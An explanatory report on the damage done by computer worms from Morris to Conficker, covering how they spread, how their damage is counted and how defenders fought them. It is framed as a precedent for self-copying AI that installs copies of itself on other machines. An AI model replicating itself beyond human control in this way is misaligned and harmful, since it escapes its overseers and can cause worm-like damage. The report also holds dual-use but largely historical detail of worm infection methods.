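# How much damage computer worms have done, from Morris to NotPetya, and what that says about self-copying AI

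## What a computer worm is and how its damage is counted

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without a person directing each step. Worms first drew wide notice in November 1988, when one spread to thousands of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the Internet. The costliest worm so far, in 2017, probably caused around $10 billion in losses, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit.

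Seven outbreaks show most of what worms have done. The Morris worm (1988) overloaded the machines it reached. Code Red (2001) defaced websites and flooded others with traffic, and Slammer (2003) clogged networks just by copying itself. Conficker (2008) gave its operators control of about ten million machines, which they hardly used. Stuxnet (2010) damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. WannaCry (2017) encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and NotPetya (2017) wiped disks, mostly in Ukraine.

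People now cite this record in arguments about self-copying AI, meaning an AI system that can set up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Rohlf (2024), for example, treats worms as the precedent for it in *AI Replication*. Some people see the limited harm from worms as a reason for calm about such systems, while others argue that worms did limited harm only because they had no aims of their own.

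### Worms, viruses, botnets and break-ins

The usual distinction between a worm and a virus is that a virus needs a user's help to spread. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a virus as code that infects a file that doesn't move on its own, so someone has to do something with the file before the virus can spread. A worm can spread without that help by exploiting a flaw in a widely used network service. Viruses therefore tend to spread more slowly, and by 2003 a large antivirus industry existed to catch them.

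The line between worms and viruses has never been firm. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), who analysed the 1988 program at MIT, called it a virus, while Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, called it a worm because it ran independently and could pass a complete working copy of itself to other machines. InformIT's *Strategies of Computer Worms* treats worms as a subclass of viruses and adds that even the members of CARO, an organisation of antivirus researchers, do not agree on the classification.

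Email worms are harder to classify. ILOVEYOU (2000) travelled as an attachment and did nothing until the recipient opened it, so by the test above it looks like a virus. Weaver and colleagues still class it as a worm, one that a human activates. Halstead and Righetti also count it as a worm, because their definition requires only that the attacker need not compromise each system separately. The disagreement matters little for Code Red, Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya, because all of them could infect a machine without its owner doing anything.

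A botnet is a set of infected machines controlled by one operator. A worm is one way to build a botnet. Conficker built a very large one, but Slammer spread widely without giving anyone control of the machines it infected. A botnet is dangerous because of what its operator can do with it. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) mentions flooding services with traffic to knock them offline, stealing or corrupting sensitive information on a large scale, and disrupting the network in subtler ways.

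An intruder who breaks in manually has to get into each system separately, so the work grows with the number of victims. The intruder can also look around, choose what to do and stop. A worm's author does most of the work before release and has much less control afterwards. For this reason, Halstead and Righetti think a substantial part of NotPetya's damage may have been accidental.

### One infection, step by step

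The worm first has to find a machine it can infect. The simplest method is scanning, which means trying network addresses in sequence or at random. If one address in 10,000 belongs to a machine that the worm can infect, each copy needs about 10,000 tries per victim. Doubling the number of such machines cuts that to about 5,000. The machines that a worm could infect at a given time are its vulnerable population, and Weaver and colleagues note that a scanning worm spreads at a rate proportional to the size of that population. In 1988 the Internet was so sparse that most guesses would have found no machine, so the Morris worm looked up other machines in files and directories that its victims already used. A worm's author can also compile a list of targets before release, which avoids the slow early phase of spreading.

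A worm usually gets into a machine through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Suppose a web server sets aside room for 200 characters of text and never checks the length. A longer message overwrites memory that the machine uses for other purposes, and a carefully arranged one can make the machine run the sender's commands. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Weaver and colleagues attributed roughly half of the major security flaws of the previous 20 years to overflows and related attacks. The code that uses the flaw to get in, here by sending the overlong message, is called an exploit.

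A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. A vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists is called a zero-day. A patch protects only the computers it is installed on, and many organisations wait to test several patches together because an update can break something else. Blaster, another 2003 worm, appeared almost a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. Eight million infected systems still contacted Microsoft's update service for the removal tool, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004).

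Next, the worm has to copy itself to the victim machine. Slammer was so small that the exploit and the whole worm fit in a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data. Blaster needed a second step, in which the victim machine connected back to the attacking machine and downloaded the body of the worm. The new copy also has to start running. A worm that has taken over an always-on service can start at once, but one that has only written a file to the disk may have to wait until someone logs in or restarts the machine.

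A worm may also carry a payload, which is whatever it does to a machine besides copying itself. The payload might encrypt files so that the attacker can demand money for the key, or it might steal passwords. A wiper is a payload that destroys data with no working way to restore it. NotPetya was a wiper even though it displayed a ransom demand, because nobody could decrypt the affected files.

In 2003 Weaver and colleagues found that by far the most common payload was none at all or a broken one. They explained that a bug in the copying code usually stops a worm from spreading, so few people hear of it, while a worm with a bug in its payload spreads just as well. Data-damaging worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, are a minority even among the famous ones. Halstead and Righetti count 4 among 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. They worked from Tom Johansmeyer's list of attacks that hit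 many companies and that at least one public source blamed for more than $800 million in damage.

The new copy begins its own search while the old one continues. Each infection adds another searching copy, so the outbreak accelerates until few vulnerable machines remain uninfected or something interrupts it. One thing that can interrupt it is a kill switch, a condition in the worm's code that makes it stop. WannaCry checked whether a certain web address was live and, if it was, did not encrypt the machine's files.

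### The five parts of the damage

The damage from an outbreak depends on how many machines the worm infects, how much harm it does to each, how long recovery takes, how much of the loss passes to others, and what ends the outbreak. The first three give a rough sum for the loss that infected organisations bear themselves:

direct loss ≈ machines infected × (harm to each machine + cost per day out of use × days until recovery)

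This calculation ignores differences between machines, counting a shipping company's booking server the same as a spare laptop. It still shows why the number of infections alone is a poor measure of damage. A worm that reaches ten times as many machines does no more direct damage if each infection costs a tenth as much.

A worm can infect only as many machines as are vulnerable to it. The harm to each machine ranges from a slowdown under heavy load to the loss of everything on it. WannaCry mainly targeted data files and some backups, while NotPetya made the whole disk inaccessible, including the operating system. Halstead and Righetti infer that NotPetya cost more per machine.

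Recovery time depends partly on that harm and partly on the victim. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in NIST's *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, describe how an organisation moves through detection, containment, eradication and recovery. Each stage can take a long time. Staff have to identify the infected machines before they can clean them, and containment includes both stopping the spread and preventing further damage to machines already infected. The Morris worm destroyed no data, but Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Program*, reports that it disrupted normal activity and Internet connections for many days. If a worm has wiped the disks, the victim also has to rebuild the machines and find usable backups.

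Indirect loss falls on customers and suppliers whose own machines may be uninfected, for instance when an order goes unfilled. Halstead and Righetti include it. In their 2004 estimate of a worst-case worm, reported by Redmond Channel Partner, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson counted only lost productivity, repair time, lost data and damage to systems. They left out secondary losses as hard to estimate and often grossly inflated. Both positions are defensible. Indirect loss can exceed direct loss, but it is also easy to overstate, because a customer who cannot buy from one firm may buy from its rival, in which case society loses less than the first firm does.

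An outbreak can end because defenders patch or disconnect machines, because somebody triggers a kill switch, or because the worm runs out of machines to infect. None of these restores files the worm has already encrypted, so victims may still face most of the cost after the worm stops spreading.

### Infections, downtime, money and lives

Even with perfect records, people could disagree about which outbreak was the worst, because the common measures track different parts of the damage. Halstead and Righetti give these figures for five of the seven outbreaks:

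| Outbreak | Machines infected | Main effect | Worldwide loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (2008) | about 10 million | a botnet that its operators barely used | no reliable estimate |
| NotPetya (2017) | about 670,000 | wiped disks | about $10 billion |
| Code Red (2001) | about 360,000 | defaced websites and floods of traffic | no reliable estimate |
| WannaCry (2017) | about 230,000 | encrypted files | about $1 billion, perhaps up to $4 billion |
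| Slammer (2003) | more than 75,000 | heavy network traffic, no payload | no reliable estimate |

Conficker infected roughly 15 times as many machines as NotPetya, but it would be strange to call it 15 times as bad. The counts are also unreliable. NotPetya's 670,000 goes back to one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company, who estimated 500,000 infections in Ukraine from cases he had seen himself. Halstead and Righetti then scaled this up using a separate estimate that Ukraine had 75% of the total. A raw count also ignores the size of the network. The Morris worm infected thousands of machines to Conficker's millions, but there were only 60,000 machines for it to infect.

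Ranking worms by downtime can reverse their order by number of infections. A worm that disables 100,000 machines for an hour causes 100,000 machine-hours of downtime, while one that disables 1,000 machines for 30 days causes 720,000. Worms that do harm only through the traffic they generate tend to be like the first, because networks recover fairly quickly once the traffic stops. Downtime still leaves out lost data and what the machines were used for.

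Most comparisons measure damage in money, which puts repair, lost data and lost business on one scale. This also gives more weight to richer victims. In one of their estimates for NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti assume that an infection in Germany cost 17 times as much as one in Ukraine, because German output per person was 17 times higher. That may be right as accounting, but they acknowledge that a given loss matters more to a poorer person, so a dollar total can understate the harm to Ukrainians. Money is an even worse measure for Stuxnet, which did fairly little economic damage but mattered because it may have delayed Iran's uranium enrichment by several months.

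Financial losses also don't measure harm to health. A hospital that turns patients away for a day may lose little revenue, even if a patient dies because treatment came too late. WannaCry struck hospitals in England, but Halstead and Righetti leave health effects out of their estimates, so the $1 billion in the table includes nothing for harm to patients.

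## How copying alone does damage: Morris, Code Red and Slammer

Morris, Code Red and Slammer all spread widely without destroying files, so none of them is a data-damaging worm as Halstead and Righetti define the term. Most of the harm came from the copying itself. Extra copies used up processor time, scanning traffic filled network links, and staff spent days cleaning up. Code Red carried a payload, but it did little more than deface some web pages, and its planned attack on the White House website failed.

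### Morris: many copies on one machine

Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers that used a version of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it got into them. The worm used a debugging option in a common mail program that let a remote sender put commands where the recipient's address should go. It also sent 536 bytes to finger, a service that gave outsiders information about a machine's users, and so overflowed the 512-byte buffer set aside for each request. It guessed passwords by trying the user's own name and the account name spelled backwards, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's dictionary. Some sites reported that such guesses broke more than half of their passwords. Many machines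 also kept lists of other machines whose users they would admit without a password, and the worm tried the machines on those lists.

The worm did most of its damage by infecting the same machine again and again. Morris had written a check to prevent this. A new copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if the two made contact, one of them, picked at random, would quit. But the copy due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first, and on a busy machine the two sometimes failed to make contact. One copy in seven also skipped the check and kept running. Spafford thinks these copies were probably the main reason machines became overloaded. He suggests that Morris may have included them so that defenders couldn't shut the worm down by planting a fake copy.

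A machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to infect it between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from computers at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 copies would have skipped the check for other copies and kept running.

Unix administrators judge how busy a machine is by its load average, roughly the number of programs waiting for a turn on the processor. The load average of machines that connected a site to the Internet normally stayed below 10 outside working hours. At the University of Utah, it reached 100 within about an hour of infection. Princeton's main computer crashed after its load average reached 68. Other machines ran out of memory, or out of room in the table that lists running programs, and failed completely.

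The people trying to stop the worm depended on the network that it was clogging. At 3:34 in the morning Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, anonymously posted a warning with three short instructions for stopping the worm. Overloaded machines and links delayed his warning by well over 24 hours. Spafford sent his own warning from Purdue University at 8:18, but it did not reach the University of Maryland until nine in the evening. A group at Berkeley had a partial fix by 5 a.m. and sent patches for both software flaws that evening, but the network corrupted them in transit and many sites got them only the next day. Many sites had disconnected from the Internet, which kept the worm out but cut them off from the fixes.

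Some of the downtime came from caution. SRI, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines in one of its centres and then found the worm on a third to a half of them. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the military and research parts of the network for almost a day.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that most sites had got rid of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release. Spafford found that most machines had reconnected by the following Tuesday, but that some sites were still offline more than three weeks later because they doubted the security of their systems. Two large government laboratories, NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore, told GAO that most of their losses were staff time.

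### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

The usual figure for the Morris worm, about 6,000 infected machines, began as a guess. Nobody was responsible for the Internet as a whole, so there was no official count. GAO traced the figure to press accounts, which had reportedly started from an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to the roughly 60,000 machines on the Internet.

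This works only if MIT was typical, and GAO noted that the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A site without the right Suns and VAXes had no machines the worm could infect. At the University of Pennsylvania, for instance, the worm made 210 attempts over 12 hours, and all of them failed.

Two other estimates are lower. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the Internet told GAO that the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford later wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. The abstract of Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, gives 6,200 machines, which looks more like a real count, but it also dates the outbreak to November 1987, a year too early.

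The lower range seems somewhat more credible, since the Harvard researcher at least asked users at more than one site, but it is still very wide. The same researcher estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million.

### Code Red: counting infections from empty addresses

The count of infected machines is much more reliable for Code Red. The worm attacked Microsoft's IIS web server through a buffer overflow that the security company eEye had made public on 18 June 2001. Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and the first version of the worm appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because of a programming error. Each copy was supposed to choose its targets at random, but its random-number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A version without this error began to spread on 19 July and infected 359,104 machines in less than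 14 hours.

That number comes from *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy of CAIDA, a network-measurement group at the University of California, San Diego. They counted infections by watching unused Internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so most of the traffic that arrives there comes from scanning. Their main block covered one in every 256 possible addresses. An infected machine tried about 11 addresses a second, so on average it would hit the block about once every 23 seconds. SDSC, the supercomputer centre that housed CAIDA, reported that Vern Paxson supplied data from two more networks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory.

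Moore and colleagues counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two web connection requests to computers that did not exist. Requiring two requests helped exclude attacks that forge random sender addresses. The count could still include ordinary scanners, but before the outbreak only 100 to 600 machines had sent unsolicited requests to the block in any two hours. Even at the higher rate, scanners would add only about 7,000 machines to the total in a full day.

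The data also had gaps. At 16:30 UTC, in the middle of the outbreak, a filter that the university had installed to relieve congestion cut off the main monitor. The researchers then had to rely on sampled router records, which also had a half-hour gap. Because they saw only a sample of the worm's traffic, they treat their count at any moment as a lower bound.

A more serious problem is that addresses don't match machines one to one. Several computers on a private network can share one public address, so the count can miss some of them. Many Internet providers also give a customer a new address at each connection, so the same computer can be counted more than once. In August, Moore and colleagues saw about two million addresses spreading the worm over two weeks, but never more than about 143,000 of them in any ten minutes. They concluded that address counts are unreliable over periods longer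 than a day. The July figure covers a single day, so it should be much less affected.

### What Code Red did to the machines it reached

Code Red did little to most of these machines. It stayed in memory, so restarting a computer removed it, although the worm could reinfect the computer before its owner finished installing the patch. On some servers, the first version replaced web pages with a message claiming that Chinese hackers were responsible. Moore and colleagues found no evidence for or against this claim. They say the second version defaced pages too, while Staniford and colleagues say the defacements had stopped by then.

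Some equipment failed even though the worm could not infect it. Many routers, switches, modems and printers had built-in web pages for changing their settings. When an infected machine sent one of them a copy of the worm, the unusual request could make the device crash or restart.

The effect on the Internet as a whole is less clear. In a 30 July message to network operators, *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, claffy (2001) said that CAIDA had seen some difference in overall performance but was still writing up the results. The CAIDA team had measured how many machines the worm infected, which does not directly show how long anyone was without a service.

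The worm probably also did less harm because many of the infected machines were home or office desktops, and an hour without a desktop generally costs much less than an hour without a busy company's website. In August the number of active infections rose sharply at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening. Companies don't usually switch off their public web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The researchers could classify fewer than half of the machines from their names, and most of those used home broadband or dial-up connections, so this evidence is only suggestive.

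Code Red was also designed to attack the White House website. It would spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, and from the 20th to the 28th every infected machine would flood the site with traffic. This is a denial-of-service attack, in which a server receives too many requests to answer its real visitors. It failed because the worm sent its traffic to the site's numeric address. Visitors type a name, which the network translates into that address, so the site's owner can change the address without changing the name. SpaceDaily reported that someone alerted the White House webmaster, who changed the address. There was time for a warning because two eEye researchers had taken the first version of the worm apart on 13 July, a week before the attack was due to start.

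### Why growth looks exponential and then stops

To describe Code Red's spread, Staniford and colleagues used the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of infected machines at time t, and dN/dt is the number of new infections per unit of time. K is the vulnerable population. The rate r is the number of new machines that one copy infects per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. (Staniford and colleagues write the same equation with the letters assigned differently.)

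The equation follows from random scanning. N copies that each find r vulnerable machines per hour would cause rN new infections per hour if none of those machines already had the worm. Once a fraction N/K of the vulnerable machines is infected, only the remaining fraction, 1 − N/K, can be newly infected, so the rate falls to rN(1 − N/K).

Suppose there are 100,000 vulnerable machines and r is 2 per hour. When the worm has infected 100 of them, it is infecting new ones at about 200 an hour. The rate peaks at 50,000 an hour, when there are 50,000 infected machines. At 99,000 it has dropped to about 2,000 an hour, because 99% of the vulnerable machines that the copies find already have the worm.

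Early in an outbreak, N/K is close to zero, so the equation is almost dN/dt = rN and N grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. At this stage, no one can tell from the curve where the growth will stop. Growth is fastest when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable population, then slows until the curve flattens out at K.

Every infected machine keeps trying addresses even after the worm stops spreading, so in this model the total scanning traffic is proportional to N. Traffic peaks when the worm has almost nothing left to infect, and it stays at that level until people remove or block the worm. A worm that does its damage through traffic therefore does much of its harm after it has finished spreading.

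The equation also gives a rough idea of how long an outbreak takes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer, also called Sapphire. Starting from one machine, Code Red needs about 18.5 doublings to reach 359,000 machines, which takes about 11.4 hours. Slammer needs about 16.2 doublings to reach 75,000, which takes about 2.3 minutes.

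This calculation assumes that the doubling never slows down. In the logistic equation it does, so after the same 11.4 hours or 2.3 minutes the worm has infected only half of the vulnerable machines. Going from half to 90% takes another 3.2 times the early doubling time. The table also includes a second estimate for Code Red, based on the rate of 1.8 per hour that Staniford and colleagues fitted to its traffic.

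| | Code Red, 37-minute doubling | Code Red, r = 1.8 per hour | Slammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 23 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Vulnerable machines assumed | 359,000 | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Time to infect half | 11.4 hours | 7.1 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| Time to infect 90% | 13.3 hours | 8.3 hours | 2.7 minutes |

The second estimate for Code Red, a growth rate of 1.8 per hour, fits the observations better than the 37-minute doubling time. The worm began to spread at about 10:00 UTC, and the CAIDA researchers saw new infections peak at around 16:30, at more than 2,000 a minute. A rate of 1.8 per hour puts the halfway point at about 17:00 and implies a peak of about 2,700 infections a minute. A 37-minute doubling time puts the halfway point after 21:00 and implies a peak of only about 1,700.

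Slammer's published figures don't quite agree either. The technical report that gives the doubling time as 8.5 seconds also gives a rate of about seven new infections a minute for each copy at first. In the logistic equation, that rate would mean a doubling time of about 6 seconds. The 8.5 seconds may have come from dividing a minute by seven.

We can check this from the scanning speed. A copy that tries s random addresses per second should find vulnerable machines at a rate of s × K / 4.3 billion per second, where K is the number of vulnerable machines and 4.3 billion is the number of possible addresses. For Slammer, 4,000 tries a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines give a doubling time of about 10 seconds, closer to 8.5 than to 6. But for Code Red, the same calculation gives about 13 minutes, much faster than either estimate in the table. The formula is only a rough guide, perhaps because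 some of the machines it counts were switched off or behind firewalls.

### What the equation leaves out

To simplify their model, Staniford and colleagues treated the vulnerable population as fixed, although people were patching machines and switching them on and off. They also assumed that every infected machine stayed infected, scanned at the same rate whatever its connection, and chose addresses completely at random. Even so, the curve matched Code Red's traffic in July fairly well until midnight UTC, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading. By then it had reached most of the machines it was going to find.

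The curve is less useful for counting machines. Some infected computers had their clocks set wrong, so the worm kept spreading from them after its stopping date, and it began to spread widely again on 1 August. This time the fitted rate, r, was about 0.7 per hour instead of 1.8. Since r is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40% as many were vulnerable as in July.

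Moore and colleagues found a smaller change. Each day from 24 July they tested 10,000 machines chosen at random from those infected on 19 July, and only 32% had the patch when the worm returned. They also saw about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, about three-quarters of the July number. Testing machines directly seems the better way to measure how many people had installed the patch. The patched share rose to 64% only after Code Red came back, so nearly half of the people who hadn't installed the patch apparently needed a second outbreak to persuade them.

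Code Red II, an unrelated worm, used the same flaw as Code Red in August 2001. It chose a completely random address only one time in eight and otherwise tried addresses close to its own, where machines were more likely to run the same software. It could infect one organisation's network very quickly while spreading more slowly elsewhere. A single growth rate can't describe that pattern, and Staniford and colleagues didn't try to write an equation for it.

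The logistic model also assumes that infecting a machine again changes nothing, because the number of infected machines stays the same. That is reasonable for predicting how far a worm will spread. But in 1988 the Morris worm brought machines to a halt by infecting them repeatedly, so a curve of the number of infected machines would miss most of the damage.

### Slammer: a worm that clogged its own path

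Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. A patch had existed for about six months. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

Slammer was so fast because it never waited for a reply. It put the exploit and the rest of its code into one 404-byte packet, sent it, and went straight on to the next address. Code Red had to open a connection before it could send its code, which meant sending a request and waiting for a reply. Most random addresses have no web server, so its copies spent most of their time waiting for replies that never came. Even with about 100 attempts running at once, an infected machine got through only about 11 addresses a second.

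Only the speed of an infected machine's network connection limited how fast Slammer could send copies. Stuart Staniford, who worked on the analysis, told reporters that an infected machine could send about 300 copies a second over a one-megabit link and 30,000 over a 100-megabit link, according to ScienceBlog. The highest rate the researchers observed directly was 26,000 a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000, more than 300 times Code Red's rate.

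At this speed, the worm soon congested the networks it needed to spread. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million 404-byte packets a second, or nearly 180 gigabits. The total then levelled off, because many links were full and some networks had shut down under the load. If about 75,000 machines sent those 55 million packets, each was sending only about 730 a second, less than a fifth of the early average. New copies had to share links with older ones, so each added less to the growth than the equation predicts. This helps explain why Slammer may have taken up to ten minutes to reach 90%, rather than the 2.7 minutes the equation gives.

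Defenders acted too late to limit the number of infections. Within an hour, many sites were using their routers or firewalls to block packets addressed to the port that Slammer used. (A port is a number that tells a computer which service a packet is for.) By then the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine, but blocking still removed much of the traffic, which was the main source of harm.

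Blocking Slammer's port was also unusually easy, because few important services needed it across the Internet. Code Red used the port for ordinary web traffic, so when some Internet providers blocked that port, they also cut off legitimate websites. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used such a port, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the real number was higher. Because of two mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator, each copy cycled through only part of the Internet's addresses. Some copies never tried any of the addresses the researchers were watching, so they weren't counted. The mistakes didn't protect many machines, because different copies started at different points and together covered the whole Internet.

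### Cash machines, emergency terminals and flights

Slammer infected about a fifth as many machines as Code Red, but a single infection could affect many more people. An infected database server could usually send data much faster than its organisation's Internet connection could carry it. One or two such servers filled the connection, and every computer at the site lost access, infected or not.

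The traffic also crashed network equipment. Moore and colleagues think the volume of data, the number of packets and the constant stream of new destinations together used up the processing power or memory of routers and switches. Several switches in Berkeley's computer science department failed. Most companies that run the Internet's main long-distance links seem to have kept their networks stable, although there were some reports of disruption.

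Slammer disrupted services that most people would not have connected with a database flaw. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed. In Bellevue, Washington, the terminals that emergency staff used to enter data from 911 calls stopped working. Airlines cancelled flights, and the worm interfered with elections.

Moore and colleagues rely on press reports for the cash machines and the emergency terminals, which are weaker evidence than their own measurements of the traffic. The Bellevue failure was also limited, since losing a data-entry terminal slows down a dispatcher but doesn't necessarily stop a call from getting through. Still, these failures happened even though the worm had no payload.

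An administrator could easily clean an infected machine by restarting the server and then installing the patch or closing the port, one expert told IT World Canada. But Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said a slightly larger version of the worm could have erased the hard drives of infected machines, SpaceDaily reported. In 1989, computer experts had told GAO much the same about the Morris worm.

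The flood of traffic also exposed Slammer almost immediately. Moore and colleagues estimate that if it had stopped scanning after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. The worm could have stayed on more than 75,000 computers and done harm later.

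## How infected machines are controlled, and why Conficker's were barely used

Conficker, unlike Slammer, was built to stay quietly on the machines it infected. It appeared in November 2008, spread to millions of Windows computers and left them ready to receive instructions. For a few weeks in 2009 its authors used some of them to send spam and sell fake antivirus software, but no larger attack followed.

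The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the working group, an informal alliance of companies and researchers, fought the worm. It draws on interviews with 15 of the group's members, who also reviewed the draft, so it is better evidence of what the defenders did than of how much difference they made.

### A new list of domains every day

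Conficker infected computers through a buffer overflow in a Windows service that accepts requests from other computers. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule, because attackers already had code that used the flaw. Conficker appeared four weeks later. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to get into a network that the research institute SRI was monitoring. Most of them probably carried older malware. By nine the next morning, the rate was 115,000 an hour. The security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

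A second version, Conficker B, came out on 29 December. It also spread through USB sticks and by guessing weak passwords on shared folders, so it reached computers that Conficker A could not.

The operator of a botnet needs a way to send it orders. Earlier botnets contacted a few dozen fixed domains (names such as example.com), and defenders had learned to block them. Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domains each day. Its creators could run the same calculation in advance, register one of the domains and leave new code there for the infected machines to collect. Defenders had to control or block all 250 domains every day to prevent this.

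Researchers soon worked out the calculation, so they also knew the lists in advance. They could register a domain and direct it to their own server, called a sinkhole, which recorded the address of every infected machine that contacted it. They couldn't easily use the domain to take over the botnet, because Conficker's creators had used encryption to prevent this.

### The race to register the domains

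The defenders could learn from a recent failed effort against Srizbi, a large spam botnet. In late 2008 the security company FireEye began registering Srizbi's domains before its operators could. After about two weeks FireEye couldn't afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

This time, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the Internet's domain names, agreed to waive its registration fees. The companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz joined the effort, and the Chinese authorities agreed to block the names ending in .cn. When the working group announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had registered every domain Conficker would generate over the next ten days. That day, Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's authors.

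Four days later researchers identified a version that could receive new code without contacting a domain. Conficker C followed around the start of March. It was programmed to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, using more than 100 endings, mostly country codes. It also let infected machines pass new code directly to one another.

The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries. Some replied that they would need a court order to block a domain someone already owned, but the vast majority cooperated. The group also had to keep blocking the domains on the older lists, and in March it missed two or three (the Rendon Group gives both numbers). Conficker's authors used those domains to update more machines, and nearly a million ended up with Conficker C.

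The longer list may have been less of a threat than it looked. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 domains a day. If it picked them at random, a single domain registered by the worm's authors would reach about 1% of the Conficker C machines that day, and they would need about 69 domains to reach half. Some members of the group thought the list was a decoy meant to waste their time, and that the real danger was machines passing code directly to each other.

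Journalists covered 1 April heavily, although the working group had told them that it expected no major event that day, and nothing happened. A week later, Conficker's authors delivered new software through the direct connections between machines, without using the domains.

### Spam and fake antivirus

Conficker therefore did have a payload, although people often say it never used one. The April version, Conficker E, installed Waledac, which sends spam, and SpyProtect 2009, a fake antivirus program that tries to frighten users into paying for it. The authors programmed Conficker E to remove itself on 3 May and leave Conficker C in place. Some researchers took this fixed end date as a sign that the authors had rented the machines to another criminal group.

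The income from this fraud is uncertain. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, report that the fake antivirus cost $50 to $100 and that nearly a million people bought it. Citing press reports, they add that police in several countries arrested people connected with the $72 million scheme in 2011. Conficker can hardly have produced all of these sales. The program went mainly to machines that already had Conficker C, and defenders saw only a little over a million addresses with that version in April 2009, so nearly every owner would have had to pay. It seems more likely that the sellers also reached victims in other ways and that the $72 million includes those sales.

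Accounts of the harm to particular organisations mostly just list infections. Conficker reached computers at the UK Ministry of Defence in early January 2009, and the French and German armed forces also had significant infections. It also infected computers connected to hospital equipment, some of which were reinfected from USB sticks after being cleaned. The Rendon Group gives no downtime or cost for any of these cases. Halstead and Righetti could find no credible damage estimates for the major worms of this period, although a figure of $9.1 billion for Conficker's worldwide cost has circulated.

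Conficker also took up the time of people who would otherwise have worked on other threats. One member of the working group thought this was partly why Zeus, a profitable piece of criminal malware, had grown so large.

### Infected machines and usable machines

Estimates of Conficker's size vary widely, partly because they cover different versions and partly because some count computers and others count Internet addresses. In the table, the figure for the whole of 2009 comes from Asghari and colleagues, and the other figures come from the Rendon Group.

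| Period | Estimate | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million computers | A |
| Peak, according to the security company F-Secure | 15 million computers | all |
| April 2009 | over 1 million addresses | C |
| Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million computers, at about 6 million addresses | A and B |
| December 2009 | 300,000 to 400,000 addresses | C |
| February to December 2009 | 223 million addresses | all |

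Changing addresses inflate the last row, as they did Code Red's count in August 2001, but over a much longer period. Even if Conficker had infected 15 million computers, 223 million addresses would be about 15 per computer. The error also differs between countries. A Dutch customer might keep the same address for months, while a German customer usually got a new one every 24 hours, so a weekly count of addresses would overstate German infections relative to Dutch ones. Asghari and colleagues left India out of their study because many customers of the same provider there shared an address.

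For the other countries, they counted the different addresses seen in each hour and averaged the counts. Few machines change address within an hour, so few are counted twice. This method misses machines that are switched off or don't make contact during that hour, so it can't give the total number infected, but it works well for tracking a rise or fall.

Conficker's authors could use far fewer machines than they had infected. Most of the infections were Conficker A and B, and from February 2009 defenders blocked nearly all the domains those versions relied on. That left mainly the machines with Conficker C, perhaps a million at first and fewer than half as many by December. A botnet of that size could still do a lot of harm.

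### Why the authors did so little with it

In March 2009 Phillip Porras of SRI warned that, in the worst case, someone could use Conficker to disrupt whole countries or the Internet. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed credited the Conficker Working Group with preventing the worm's authors from gaining control of the botnet.

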